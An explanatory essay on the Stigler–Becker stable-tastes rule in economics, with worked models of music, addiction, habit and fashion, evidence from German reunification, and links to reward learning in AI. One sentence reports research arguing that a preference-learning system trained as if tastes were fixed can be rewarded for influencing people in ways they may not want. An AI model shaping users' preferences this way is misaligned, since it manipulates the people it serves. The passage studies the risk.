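# Stable tastes or changing tastes: the Stigler–Becker rule in economics and in AI preference learning

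## One change in behavior, two explanations

The stable-tastes rule is a principle of method in economics. Economists who follow it explain changes in what people do by changes in prices, incomes, information and skill, and never by a change in what people like. The rule comes from George Stigler and Gary Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), named after the Latin maxim that there is no disputing about tastes. Stigler and Becker took the maxim to mean that tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, stay the same over time and are the same for everyone. Most readers take it as advice to stop arguing once a disagreement comes down to taste. Under the stable-tastes rule, an economist who meets a puzzling change in behavior should therefore keep looking for a change in prices or incomes.

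### Tastes, budgets and skill

Economists describe a choice by separating what a person wants from what the person can have. A utility function represents the wants by assigning each option a number, with higher numbers for options the person ranks higher. Only the order matters, so scoring coffee 2 and tea 1 describes the same preference as scoring them 200 and 100. "Taste", or preference, means this ranking, as distinct from what the person can afford or knows. A budget is the set of options the person can have, given income and prices. Time is also a budget, since an hour spent on music can't be spent on something else. In the standard theory, the person picks the highest-ranked option within the budget.

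Once we separate what people want from their means of getting it, we can explain much of their changing behavior without a change in taste. A family that eats less beef after the price doubles may like beef as much as ever. Someone who stops buying a brand of rice after reading that it contains arsenic has learned something new, but presumably cares about her health as much as before. Human capital, the skill and knowledge a person builds up through training or practice, can also change behavior without changing tastes. A reader who has learned Spanish gets more from a Spanish novel than she did before. In *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, Jacobs (2016) gives the example of a person whose willingness to trade ice cream for winter boots changes between January and July, even though prices and income stay the same. An economist can describe both months with one utility function by letting utility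 depend on the weather as well.

An economist can always explain a change in behavior by writing down a new utility function, or by finding something else that changed over the same period and adding it to the old one. If she finds nothing, she can still suppose that some unobservable factor changed. Jacobs names human capital, as Stigler and Becker use it, as a prime example of such a factor. Whether preferences are stable is therefore, strictly speaking, "a matter of definition".

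Machine learning's counterpart to the utility function is the reward function, which gives a numerical score to each outcome or action. A preference learner is an AI system that infers a reward function from human choices, ratings or demonstrations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of tuning chatbots, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and engineers fit a reward function to the picks. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the reward as a latent utility, a quantity that nobody observes directly. In the usual formula, the chance that a person picks one answer over another depends only on the gap between their scores. Scores of 3 and 2 imply that people pick the higher-scoring answer about 73 percent of the time, and so do scores of 103 and 102. Engineers therefore cannot infer the overall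 level of the scores from the comparisons, and have to set it arbitrarily or ignore it. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), most methods for making AI systems act as people want assume that the preferences they elicit do not change.

### The music example

Take a person with 10 free hours a week, which she divides between music and everything else. Let t be her hours of music and S her listening skill, meaning her ability to follow a fugue, say, or to hear what a soloist is doing with a tune. Suppose that she maximizes

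2√(S·t) + (10 − t).

The term in brackets counts each hour of other activity as one unit of utility. The square root means that skill makes listening more rewarding and that each further hour of music adds less than the hour before. At t hours of music, extra listening adds utility at a rate of √(S/t) per hour and replaces other activity worth 1 unit per hour. She does best when the two rates are equal, which happens at t = S.

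When her skill is 1, she listens for one hour and spends nine on other things. Some years later her skill has risen to 4, and she listens for four hours. Her utility function has not changed. Stigler and Becker explain a growing appetite for good music in a similar way, but add that listening itself builds the skill.

Now suppose instead that her skill never moves, and let a stand for her taste for music. She maximizes

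2a√t + (10 − t).

Extra listening adds a/√t per hour, so the best choice is t = a². When a rises from 1 to 2, her listening rises from one hour to four. An observer timing her would record the same change as under the other explanation, but on this account she has come to care more about music and is no better at hearing it.

The match doesn't depend on the particular numbers used. Substituting a = √S into the taste model turns 2a√t into 2√(S·t), which is the skill model. The two models then give the same score to any given division of the week, so they predict the same choice from the options she had and from any others she might have had.

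Because of that last point, charging for music and watching how she responds cannot tell the two models apart. Suppose she must work p hours of her free time to pay for each hour of listening, so that an hour of music uses up 1 + p hours. Her best choice is then to listen for S/(1 + p)² hours in the skill model and a²/(1 + p)² hours in the taste model.

| Work needed to pay for one hour of music | Listening before the change (S = 1, or a = 1) | Listening after the change (S = 4, or a = 2) |
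|---|---|---|
| None | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Half an hour | 27 minutes | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| One hour | 15 minutes | 1 hour |

Each column applies to both models. A subsidy or a ration would not help distinguish them either, because it would change only the options available to her, and she ranks any given options the same way in both models.

Two explanations that predict exactly the same behavior are observationally equivalent. The question of identification is whether unlimited data of a given kind could single out one explanation. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel 2018), a survey of how econometricians use the word, puts this question before estimation, because a larger sample does not help where identification fails. If taste (a) and skill (S) both vary in the music example, the listener maximizes 2a√(S·t) + (10 − t), and her best choice is t = a²S. A perfect record of her listening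 at every price would reveal the product a²S, but not a or S separately. If the product is 4, she may have a taste of 1 and a skill of 4, a taste of 2 and a skill of 1, or any combination in between.

This result does not depend on square roots. In *A Note on the Recoverability and Uniqueness of Changing Tastes*, Donaldson and Selden (1981) began with a person whose tastes do change and asked whether her purchases would show it. In a simple numerical version of their example, she has a sum of money for three periods and plans to spend a third of it in each. In the second period her tastes shift toward the present, and she spends three quarters of what remains, leaving a quarter for the end. She therefore spends one third, one half and one sixth of the original sum. Someone with stable tastes who had wanted those shares from the start would spend the same amounts as she does, whatever the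 prices and income. Donaldson and Selden proved the result for a wider class of preferences and concluded that demand alone can neither confirm nor refute a change of taste unless the economist first restricts the preferences under consideration. A record of her original plan would have revealed the change, but purchase data do not include plans.

### Breaking the tie

An economist who has only the hours of listening, and who wants to give one explanation, needs a tie-breaking convention, a rule for choosing among explanations that fit the data equally well. The stable-tastes rule can serve as this convention by holding a at 1 and attributing the whole change to S. A convention that held S at 1 and attributed the whole change to a would fit the hours just as well.

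Lewbel offers a test for whether such a convention is harmless. A restriction is a "free" normalization if the quantities the economist cares about come out the same with or without it. In his example, arbitrarily rescaling a model of what people would pay for a product does not affect predictions of how many people buy it, but gives wrong answers about how many dollars it is worth to them. By this test, holding taste fixed is harmless for predicting hours of music, but not for learning whether the listener is better off than she was, or whether her skill grew at all.

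The alternative is to use evidence other than choices. Suppose a listening test shows her skill rising from 1 to 2. That alone would have raised her listening from one hour to two. But she listens for four hours, so a²S = 4 and her taste must also have risen, from 1 to √2, or about 1.4.

*The Musicality of Non-Musicians* reports one such test, comparing a questionnaire on musical skills and habits with two listening tests in a large sample. In *Twin modelling reveals partly distinct genetic pathways to music enjoyment*, Bignardi, Wesseldijk and colleagues (2025) went further by comparing skill with enjoyment. They had questionnaires on music enjoyment from 9,169 Swedish twins, about 4,000 of whom had also taken a test of how well they could tell melodies, pitches and rhythms apart. The two scores correlated at only 0.19, so skill accounted for less than 4 percent of the variation in enjoyment.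 The researchers also compared twins with each other to see whether something in only one twin's life that improved that twin's ear also raised their enjoyment, and found no sign that it did.

This fits poorly with the idea that practice builds skill and skill builds pleasure, but it does not refute it. Telling two pitches apart may not be the skill that makes a long symphony worth the time. The twins took the skill test about ten years before they filled in the questionnaire, and the study compares different people, while the music example concerns one person who changes. A questionnaire about pleasure also does not measure a, because in the example her pleasure depends on both taste and skill. A separate measure can decide between the two explanations only if it measures the S in the formula, and someone has to argue that it does.

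A restriction on how skill can grow would also help. Suppose that skill comes only from practice, and that an hour of listening a week adds at most half a unit in a year. A listener who starts with a skill of 1 cannot then reach 4 in a month. If her listening jumps from one hour to four in the month after she falls in love with a cellist, growth in skill cannot explain the jump. Without some such limit, the skill model can explain any change in behavior. Jacobs quotes the economist Joel Sobel's complaint that the levels of human capital, and the way it produces enjoyment, "can be freely selected by the modeler". Jacobs also quotes Tyler Cowen's remark that a change in music's power to relax the listener is hardly a different hypothesis from a change in her taste for it. But the limit needs its own evidence, because an economist who simply assumes that skill grows slowly and that taste can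 jump is choosing the explanation by assumption, as is one who holds taste fixed.

The choice of explanation can matter a good deal even when everyone agrees on what people bought. Statisticians who measure the cost of living have to deal with shifts in demand that prices do not explain. *Measuring Aggregate Price Indexes with Taste Shocks* (Redding and Weinstein 2016) uses a model in which demand depends on a product's price divided by the taste for it, so doubling the taste affects purchases exactly as halving the price would. Redding and Weinstein applied the model to American barcode data and treated the unexplained shifts as changes in taste. The cost of living then rose about 0.4 percentage points a year more slowly than on a standard index that assumes constant tastes. They accept that one could instead hold tastes constant and leave the shifts out of the calculation. They object that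 the standard index does neither consistently, because it includes the shifts in the spending shares it uses as weights but omits them from the prices.

When both explanations fit, which one should an economist give, and what follows from the choice? The question is more pressing for a system that learns what people want while also changing them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that training such a system as if preferences were fixed can reward it for influencing people in ways they may not want.

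## Stigler and Becker's case for stable tastes

When economists trace a difference in behavior to a difference in taste, they usually stop there. Stigler and Becker, both at the University of Chicago, objected to this practice. On the usual reading of the Latin maxim, tastes are the fixed starting points of a person's behavior. We can criticize an arsonist's methods as inefficient, and we can lock him up, but we can't argue him out of wanting to burn things down. An economist who reads the maxim this way leaves tastes for others to explain, and the paper's list of candidates includes psychologists and phrenologists.

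The comparison with the Rocky Mountains combines two claims, that tastes stay the same over time and that they are the same in everyone. If both are true, a difference in taste can never explain a difference in behavior. Explaining why one person listens to more music over time requires only the first claim. Stigler and Becker offered much less support for the second. They wrote that they had not examined differences in taste between rich and poor, or between any other groups, but added that assuming such differences had never explained anything significant.

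### Judging the assumption by its results

Stigler and Becker proposed to choose between the two views by their "comparative analytical productivities", meaning how much each lets economists explain. They did not claim to have measured tastes and found them constant. They limited their thesis of stable tastes to widespread or persistent behavior, so a single odd purchase does not count against it. They accepted that nobody could prove it directly, because it is a claim about the world, not a theorem.

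Stigler and Becker acknowledged some puzzles they could not solve this way, such as why there is inflation and why polygynous families have become so rare. They also repeated their late colleague Reuben Kessel's explanation of why few Jews farm. He reasoned that people who have often had to flee persecution do better to invest in business skills and education, which they can take with them, than in land. On this account, what might look like a cultural taste for city trades is a sensible response to risk. Stigler and Becker added that someone could then ask why these people are Jews and not Christians or Muslims.

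Stigler and Becker argued from four kinds of behavior that seem to show tastes changing: addiction, habit, responses to advertising, and fashion. They chose these cases instead of citing the whole body of successful economics, most of which assumes stable tastes. In each case they set out to show that stable tastes could explain the behavior and that economists learned something by explaining it that way.

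Stigler and Becker mainly object that changes in tastes explain behavior too easily. They give the economist "endless degrees of freedom", with no limit on what she may adjust to make the explanation fit. Suppose a town starts buying less beef. If the economist attributes this to a higher price, she is committed to saying that the price really rose, that other towns facing the same rise should also cut back, and that purchases should recover if the price falls. If she says that the town now likes beef less, she commits herself to very little, and she could also have used a change in tastes to explain an increase.

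Becker argues similarly in *The Economic Approach to Human Behavior* (1976) that assuming stable preferences stops an economist from inventing a shift in preferences whenever a prediction fails. Becker thought the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who explained all conduct by pleasure and pain, often produced tautologies partly because he did not hold preferences fixed. In *The Unchanging Soul of Neoclassical Economics*, Ostapiuk also reads the assumption as Becker's protection against tautology, but thinks the protection failed.

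Becker saw that his own method carried a similar risk. When people pass up what looks like a profitable opportunity, the economist assumes that taking it has some hidden cost. Becker admitted that this assumption completes the theory in an "almost tautological" way, much as physicists preserve the conservation of energy by assuming uses of energy that they sometimes cannot observe. He thought the theory's predictions justified the assumption. His theory of health, for example, implies that more education leads to better health and lower spending on medical care, because educated people get more health out of the same care. If education simply made people care more about their health, we would expect them to spend more on it. Cases like this support the rule most strongly, because explaining the behavior by skill leads to different predictions than the simplest explanation by taste.

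### Goods, commodities and shadow prices

Stigler and Becker treated people's tastes for commodities as fixed. By commodities they meant the things a person ultimately wants, which she produces for herself from goods, time and skill. Becker's examples of what these deeper preferences concern were health, prestige, sensual pleasure, benevolence and envy. The rule would quickly fail if it applied to particular goods, since people start and stop buying them all the time. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. Her ranking of wood and bricks can therefore change while her wish for warmth stays the same.

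In symbols, a household maximizes

U(Z₁, Z₂, …, Zₘ),

where each Z is an amount of one commodity. It makes each commodity according to a production function,

Zᵢ = fᵢ(Xᵢ, tᵢ, S, Yᵢ).

Here Xᵢ stands for the goods that go into commodity i, tᵢ for the household's time, S for its skills and other human capital, and Yᵢ for any other inputs. The stable-tastes rule fixes U but allows everything inside the production functions to change.

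Economists had built this theory over the preceding dozen years. Becker (1965) treated the cost of time the same way as the cost of goods. Robert Michael (1972), in *Human Capital and Consumption*, worked out how human capital affects what households can produce, what commodities cost them and how well off they are. Michael and Becker then presented the combined theory in *On the New Theory of Consumer Behavior* (1973), which stressed how much behavior the theory could explain with stable tastes.

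No shop sells commodities, so they have no market price. They have a shadow price, which is what it costs the household to produce one more unit. In the simplest case, this is the cost of the goods plus the value of the time:

πᵢ = (goods per unit × their prices) + (hours per unit × the value of an hour).

A home-cooked dinner that takes $6 of groceries and half an hour of work costs $16 if the cook's time is worth $20 an hour. The cost falls to $11 if practice halves the cooking time, or rises to $26 if her wage doubles instead. Grocery prices are the same in both cases. If she orders takeout after a promotion because cooking now costs her more, a neighbor might wrongly conclude that she has lost her taste for cooking.

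Shadow prices exist even without money. Becker described a person whose only scarce resource is time. The shadow price of each commodity is then the time it takes to produce one more unit. The person does best when the ratio of any two shadow prices equals the ratio of the two commodities' marginal utilities.

The theory also defines income differently. A household's full income is the most money it could earn with its time and other resources. Someone who has 100 usable hours a week and can earn $20 for each has a full income of $2,000, even if she works only 40 hours and takes home $800. Stigler and Becker divided full income by an index of shadow prices to get real income. Learning to cook lowers the shadow price of her meals, so it raises her real income even if her pay stays the same.

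All this gives the economist many more prices and incomes to search through, which makes the rule workable but also makes the search harder to check. Nobody can count units of prestige, for example, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that household production functions are very difficult to determine.

### Why listening to music grows with exposure

Alfred Marshall, the Victorian economist, observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. This looks like an exception to the law of diminishing marginal utility, under which each additional unit of a good adds less satisfaction than the one before. Marshall replied that the law assumes there is no time for the man's character or tastes to change. Stigler and Becker thought that calling this a change of taste explained nothing, and offered an account in which the listener's tastes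 stay the same.

The listener wants two commodities, music appreciation (M) and everything else (Z). She produces appreciation from listening time and musical skill:

M = M(t, S).

More time gives more appreciation, more skill gives more appreciation, and skill makes each hour of listening more productive. Her skill in year j depends in turn on what she has listened to before, and on her education and other human capital, E:

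Sⱼ = h(Mⱼ₋₁, Mⱼ₋₂, …, Eⱼ).

Skill of this kind is consumption capital, a stock that past consumption builds and that changes what a person gets from consuming now. Stigler and Becker call the addiction "beneficial" if past appreciation always adds to the stock.

The listener with ten free hours a week fits this scheme if we write appreciation as skill times hours, M = S·t. Her utility, 2√(S·t) + (10 − t), is then 2√M + Z. A unit of appreciation takes her an hour when her skill is 1 and 15 minutes when it is 4. She responds to the higher skill by listening more, just as people usually buy more of something when its price falls. With more skill and more listening, her appreciation rises from 1 unit to 16.

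She also ignores the future, however. A listener who knows that listening builds skill has a further reason to listen now, because today's music will make later music cheaper to enjoy. Stigler and Becker therefore wrote the shadow price of appreciation in year j as

πⱼ = w/MPⱼ − Aⱼ.

Here w is the value of an hour and MPⱼ is the extra appreciation that one more hour of listening yields, so w/MPⱼ is the immediate cost of one more unit of appreciation. Aⱼ is the value today of the listening time that this unit will save her in later years. If a unit takes an hour now but will save her the equivalent of 15 minutes later, its real price is the value of 45 minutes. Some of her listening is therefore an investment, so when she is young she listens more than the present pleasure alone would justify.

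Over her life, two effects change the price in opposite directions. As her skill grows, the immediate cost falls. But the investment value also falls as she ages, because she has fewer years left to use the skill, and this raises the price. At 25, having one year fewer matters little, so the growth in skill outweighs it and the price falls. In old age she has little reason to invest, and a large stock of skill takes more effort to maintain, so her skill may decline and the price may rise again. Stigler and Becker concluded that addiction to music may be stronger in the young than in the old. Their reasoning supports a falling price only for the early years, so for their main argument they assumed that the price keeps falling.

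Education enters the model through E. If schooling adds to musical skill and helps people gain more skill from exposure to music, educated people will listen to more good music even if their tastes are no finer than anyone else's. Stigler and Becker used "good" music to mean music that educated people like.

The theory's firmest prediction is about appreciation, but an observer sees hours of listening. A skilled listener needs less time for the same appreciation, so she could enjoy more music and still listen for fewer hours. Whether her hours rise or fall depends on her elasticity of demand for appreciation, the percentage by which the amount she wants rises when its price falls by one percent. If demand is elastic (above one), appreciation grows faster than skill and the hours rise; if it is inelastic, they fall. In the ten-hour example the elasticity is 2, so the hours quadruple.

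### Why heroin use can grow as the pleasure falls

For heroin, Stigler and Becker reversed one sign. The commodity is euphoria, and the user produces it with heroin and a stock of "euphoric capital". Each experience of euphoria reduces the stock, so the same dose later produces less. The shadow price becomes

πⱼ = w/MPⱼ + Aⱼ,

because today's euphoria now adds to later costs instead of reducing them. As exposure continues, euphoria gets more expensive and the user consumes less of it.

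His use of heroin may still rise. If his capital halves, he needs twice as much heroin for the same euphoria, which makes euphoria more expensive. He will use more heroin than before if he insists on nearly as much euphoria, and less if he is willing to give up a good deal of it. Growing use therefore requires inelastic demand for euphoria.

A simple version shows the pattern for both music and heroin. Output equals capital times input, so appreciation is skill times hours and euphoria is euphoric capital times doses. This version holds the cost of an hour or a dose fixed and leaves out effects on future costs.

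| Elasticity of demand | Appreciation when skill doubles | Hours of listening | Euphoria when capital halves | Doses of heroin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up 41% | down 29% | down 29% | up 41% |
| 1 | doubles | no change | halves | no change |
| 2 | quadruples | double | down 75% | halve |

Stigler and Becker used "addiction" to mean that use grows with exposure, and they argued that this happens because demand was inelastic to begin with. This reverses the common explanation that addicts respond little to price because they are addicted. They concluded that taxing a harmfully addictive good, or jailing its dealers, would reduce addicts' use only slightly and would mainly take resources away from the addicts. The same measures applied to a beneficially addictive good would mainly reduce consumption.

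This theory links how use grows over time to how it responds to price, which economists can measure separately, so it does more than rename taste change. Suppose doctors find that a drug's effect weakens with repeated use, and economists find that its users cut back sharply when the price rises. The theory then predicts that their use will not grow with exposure. An explanation based on changing tastes is consistent with any combination of growth and price response.

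But Stigler and Becker also suggested using the elasticity to infer whether an addiction is beneficial or harmful when use of a good rises with age and nobody knows which kind it is. High elasticity would point to beneficial addiction and low elasticity to harmful. An economist who infers from the price response whether the capital grows or shrinks cannot also use that response to confirm the theory. She needs separate evidence about the capital, such as a hearing test or a measure of drug tolerance. The 1977 paper has none, and the serious testing came after Becker and Kevin Murphy published their theory of rational addiction in 1988.

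In a footnote, Stigler and Becker explained that calling an addiction "harmful" means only that present consumption reduces later consumption capital, not that the addiction hurts other people or that the addict is unwise. Someone who needs ever hotter chili to get the same burn would have a harmful addiction in this sense.

In the footnote, Stigler and Becker argued that a person who takes heroin after accurately foreseeing the consequences would be worse off if someone prevented him from using it. He would be even better off using it with a technology that reduced the later damage, and they tentatively suggested methadone. Other people avoid heroin because they foresee what it would do.

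The claim about prevention follows from the mathematics of choice, because removing the best option from a list cannot help the person who picked it. This holds only if he foresees the consequences accurately and has one ranking that stays the same before, during and after the addiction. Stigler and Becker offered no evidence that actual heroin users have such foresight, but their statement is conditional and does not claim that they do. The single ranking comes from the stable-tastes rule. If heroin changes what the user wants, it is no longer obvious which of his rankings should decide whether he is better off.

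### Habit and fashion

Stigler and Becker argued that making a new decision takes effort, so people are often better off repeating their last one. They were replying to John Stuart Mill's argument, which many people would extend to ordinary households, that custom and inherited maxims influence rulers, sometimes against the rulers' own interests.

They gave the example of a shopper who can search for the lowest price before every purchase or search once and stay with the same seller for a while. The price he pays drifts upward after each search. Let C be the cost of a search, p the price just after it, and δ the rate at which the price drifts up per purchase. He then does best to search once every

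r = √(2C/(δp))

purchases. If a search costs him $10, the item costs $20 and the price drifts up by 1 percent with each purchase, he should search once every ten purchases. Someone watching him might think him loyal or set in his ways, when he is only saving himself the trouble of looking.

The same reasoning explains why a permanent change, such as rapid economic development, usually alters the behavior of the young more than that of the old. For Stigler and Becker, the two groups can respond differently even if their preferences are identical, whereas the common view is that young people are more easily dazzled by new things. An older person has spent decades acquiring skills and knowledge suited to the old conditions and has fewer years in which to benefit from new ones. If the change is temporary, learning new ways may not be worthwhile for anyone.

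Stigler and Becker suggested that tastes are stable even in fashion, which looks like the hardest case because few people now want a bustle or a ouija board. In their account, people buy fashionable goods to produce social distinction, and the wish for distinction is constant while the goods that satisfy it change. Distinction requires an audience, so there are fashions in clothes but not in automobile pistons. Fashion also favors things that don't last long, because keeping up with fashion in houses would be too expensive.

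In their model, a person's distinction is the sum of what the social environment gives him and what he contributes by his own efforts:

Rᵢ = Dᵢ + hᵢ.

Suppose his distinction is 10, with 8 from his environment and 2 from his own efforts. He gets a raise and wants 10 percent more distinction, as he wants 10 percent more of most things. He has to supply the whole increase himself, so his own contribution rises by half, from 2 to 3. This would explain why fashion behaves like a luxury. If his neighbors get raises too, their new clothes make his look worse. His environment then gives him perhaps 7, and he would have to contribute 4 to reach 11. Stigler and Becker therefore expected people in rich countries to pay more attention to fashion than people in poor ones, even if everyone had the same tastes.

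Stigler and Becker called their comments on fashion tentative. Their model helps explain who will spend on fashion and on what kinds of goods, but not why the bustle became fashionable when it did or what replaced it. They held tastes fixed in their account of advertising, as they did in the other three cases, and treated it as something that changes what consumers know or believe about a product.

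### A trivial hypothesis and a demanding one

At the end of the paper, Stigler and Becker called their hypothesis "trivial" because it only means that economists should apply standard economic logic as widely as they can. They also called it "a demanding challenge" because it means that economists should not give up on a difficult problem in the hope that another discipline will solve it.

Both descriptions suit a research rule better than a claim about human nature. "Look for a price first" can be good advice even if tastes sometimes change, because economists who follow it will find prices they would otherwise miss. Finding them would not show that tastes never change, and failing to find one would not show that tastes do change, since an economist can always search a little longer. Yet the paper opens by calling the thesis an assertion about the world. The examples support the research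 advice much better than that assertion.

Stigler and Becker were also willing to accept awkward implications of their rule. Most economists assume that people care less about the future simply because it is the future. From 1977 onward, such a person would care more about a dinner in 1984 as that year approached, so her taste for the dinner would appear to change over time. Stigler and Becker acknowledged that stable preferences, applied consistently, rule out this kind of discounting. Their music model nonetheless discounts future utility, as they noted in a footnote.

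Stigler and Becker left open why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart, and said they would welcome an explanation from economics or any other field. If everyone has the same tastes, the difference must come from prices, incomes or the capital that people start with, but they did not say which.

### Becker's extended utility function

In 1976, Becker defended the assumption of stable preferences by saying that economists had little to contribute on how preferences form. He later studied that question himself. In his *Nobel Lecture*, he said he wanted the theory to include a "much richer class of attitudes, preferences, and calculations". His unpublished writings, collected in *The Economic Approach*, include a 1992 paper on how preferences form within families and a 2001 paper on rational indoctrination and persuasion.

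The main restatement came from Becker (1996), in *Accounting for Tastes*. He divided the influence of the past into two stocks. Personal capital comes from a person's own earlier consumption and experiences, such as years of smoking or of piano lessons. Social capital comes from the influence of other people, such as friends who smoke or parents who play. Both enter an extended utility function, one fixed function that includes the person's past among its arguments:

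utility = U(present consumption, personal capital, social capital).

The function stays the same throughout a person's life, but the two stocks change. What she wants today therefore depends on her past actions and the people she has known, as well as on prices and income.

In the ten-hour example, the algebra barely has to change between the 1977 and 1996 versions. In the 1977 version, the listener uses skill to produce appreciation, and her utility depends on appreciation and other things. In the 1996 version, we can put skill directly into her utility as personal capital and let her rank hours of music. Both versions give 2√(S·t) + (10 − t) and the same behavior, but they may still differ in how she would score two particular weeks.

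| | One hour of music, nine of other things | Four hours of music, six of other things |
|---|---|---|
| Skill of 1 | 11 | 10 |
| Skill of 4 | 13 | 14 |

With a skill of 1 she prefers the week with less music, and with a skill of 4 she prefers the week with more. Most people would say that her taste in weeks has changed. In 1977, Stigler and Becker would have replied that she was ranking what the hours produced, not the hours themselves. Four hours gave her 4 units of appreciation at the lower skill and give her 16 at the higher skill, so she is choosing between different things. The extended utility function allows a simpler reply, which is that her past changed her ranking of hours, but the rule connecting her past to her ranking stayed the same.

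Dabbs thinks Becker gave up the original claim, and writes that Becker conceded the 1977 approach was unsatisfactory because tastes were too important to ignore. But Becker also reprinted the 1977 paper in the 1996 book as the second chapter, after "Preferences and Values", which suggests that he saw the new theory as a continuation.

Both views are partly right, because "taste" has two meanings. It can mean how a person ranks ordinary things such as music, cigarettes or hours of leisure. Becker conceded that tastes in this sense change, and he made the change his subject. The word can also mean how a person ranks combinations of those things and personal histories, and tastes in this sense stay fixed. The comparison of tastes to the Rocky Mountains holds only in the second sense. Two people with the same extended utility function can want quite different things if one grew up among musicians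 and the other among smokers. Saying they have the same tastes means that each would want what the other wants if they had lived the other's life. This claim is much harder to check than the claim that people like the same things.

The restatement also weakens the argument about degrees of freedom. In the 1977 theory, exposure affects behavior through shadow prices, and the theory of demand restricts how people respond to prices. When the past enters utility directly, the economist decides whether each stock makes a good more or less attractive, and by how much. This gives her back some of the freedom that Stigler and Becker wanted to take away, though she still has to specify how the stocks build up and wear away, and people who look ahead will take those effects into account.

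In exchange, the economist can compare the listener's life before and after the change. The listener's best choice scores 11 with a skill of 1 and 14 with a skill of 4. Because both scores come from one function, the economist can conclude that learning to appreciate music made the listener better off. If the listener's taste had changed instead, the two scores would come from different rankings, and comparing them would not be enough to show whether her life had improved.

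## The case that tastes change and that the change must be judged

The German economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker suspects that his colleagues have held on to fixed tastes mainly because they need them to judge an economy, not to explain behavior. Economists judge an economy by how well it gives people what they prefer. If the economy also changes what people prefer, the standard depends on the thing being judged. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2013) compares this to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table.

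Von Weizsäcker accepts much of the stable-tastes rule as advice about explanation, but he thinks judging an economy is a separate question. A ballot counts regardless of why the voter cast it, and he thinks a free society should treat many other choices the same way. Preferences represent the choices that count simply because the person made them. The freer people are, the more an economy's results depend on such choices, and the harder it is to ignore where the preferences came from.

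Harsanyi (1953), in *Welfare economics of variable tastes*, raised the problem of judging welfare when tastes change, a generation before Stigler and Becker wrote. Pollak (1978), in *Endogenous tastes in demand and welfare analysis*, returned to it the year after their paper. "Endogenous" tastes are tastes that depend on the economy itself, such as on what a person consumed last year. When tastes are endogenous, predicting demand and judging welfare become separate tasks. An economist who knows that this year's listening raises next year's taste for music can predict next year's ticket sales, but she still doesn't know whether to count the extra sales as a gain. This question doesn't arise under the stable-tastes rule, because economists use the same utility function to predict demand and to judge welfare.

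### Institutions and tastes

Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, reviewed evidence from experiments, anthropology, psychology and history, and concluded that the way a society organizes its economy appears to shape people's tastes and values. If he is right, an economist who compares two systems by how well each satisfies a given set of tastes ignores how the choice of system will affect those tastes. *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences* models this feedback, in which people's exposure to market risk forms their attitudes toward risk.

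Incentives can also change tastes, on a smaller scale. *Economic incentives and social preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2011) surveyed 50 experiments and found that rewards and penalties commonly weaken or strengthen people's altruism and sense of duty. Suppose a town starts paying residents to sort their trash. Price theory predicts more sorting. If the payment weakens residents' sense of duty, the town may get less sorting than it expected, or even less than before.

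Stigler and Becker could answer that residents always wanted their neighbors' good opinion, and that sorting trash for money no longer earns it. On this account, the payment changed what sorting produces but did not change residents' tastes. This explains their behavior well while the payment lasts. If the town stops paying and residents still sort less than they used to, the economist needs a further explanation, such as the loss of a habit.

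### East and West Germans after reunification

The division of Germany was close to an experiment on a whole economic system. The Allies divided the country after 1945 for reasons unrelated to what Germans in either half wanted from the state, and both halves have lived under the same system since 1990. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) used the division to test whether 45 years of communism had changed people's preferences.

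Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln used a large household survey in which respondents said, in 1997 and 2002, who should be responsible for the financial security of the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people who need care. The five answers ran from "only the state" to "only private forces", and the researchers counted the first two as support for the state. They grouped respondents by where they had lived before reunification, regardless of their current address, and adjusted for age, education, occupation, family and income.

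In 1997 East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than similar West Germans to want the state in charge, depending on the question. The gap was widest among people who had lived longest under communism. It was 3 to 11 points for those born after 1975 and 21 to 49 points for those born in 1930 or earlier. By 2002 the overall gap had narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points. About two thirds of the narrowing came from individuals changing their minds, and the rest from younger people replacing older ones. At that pace the gap would have closed some 20 to 40 years after reunification.

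The convergence later slowed. In *Good Bye Lenin Revisited*, Fuchs-Schündeln and Bondar (2023) added answers from 2017 and found that East Germans still favored the state more than West Germans did. Among the 2,327 people who had answered in all three years, there was no significant convergence after 2002. At the 2002 to 2017 rate, the gap on security for the sick would take another 98 years to close. Among people born in the 1990s, who never lived under communism, those with a parent from East Germany were more likely to favor the state on two of the five questions, while being born in the East themselves made no significant difference.

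Sascha Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, doubt that the division was a clean experiment. They show that many social and economic differences already existed along the future border before the war, and that a fifth of the population, not a random sample, fled west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. If the people who most disliked a strong state were the ones who left, those who stayed would favor a strong state even if communism had changed nobody's mind.

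Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln answer that in that case each person's views should have stayed the same after 1990, but they changed. This argument is better than the one from age. The oldest East Germans lived under communism longest, but they also had the most opportunity to leave before 1961, so selective flight could explain part of their larger gap. However, the argument from individual change now rests on the five years from 1997 to 2002, because the same people hardly converged afterwards.

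Even if the gap comes from communism, a defender of stable tastes could attribute it to differences in money or beliefs. East Germany was poorer, and poorer people gain more from redistribution. But Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln had already adjusted for household income, and also adjusting for the public money flowing into each German state removed about a quarter of the gap. East Germans were also 11 points more likely to agree that social conditions determine what is possible in their lives, a belief that gives people a reason to want public help whatever their tastes. Adjusting for this belief shrank the gap only slightly.

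The survey did not measure other possible explanations. Someone who has never bought private insurance finds it hard to compare policies, so arranging private security takes her more time and worry than it takes a West German. In Stigler and Becker's terms, she lacks the human capital for it. The survey question is also partly about facts, because a person who says the state "should" look after the old may only mean that the state would do it better.

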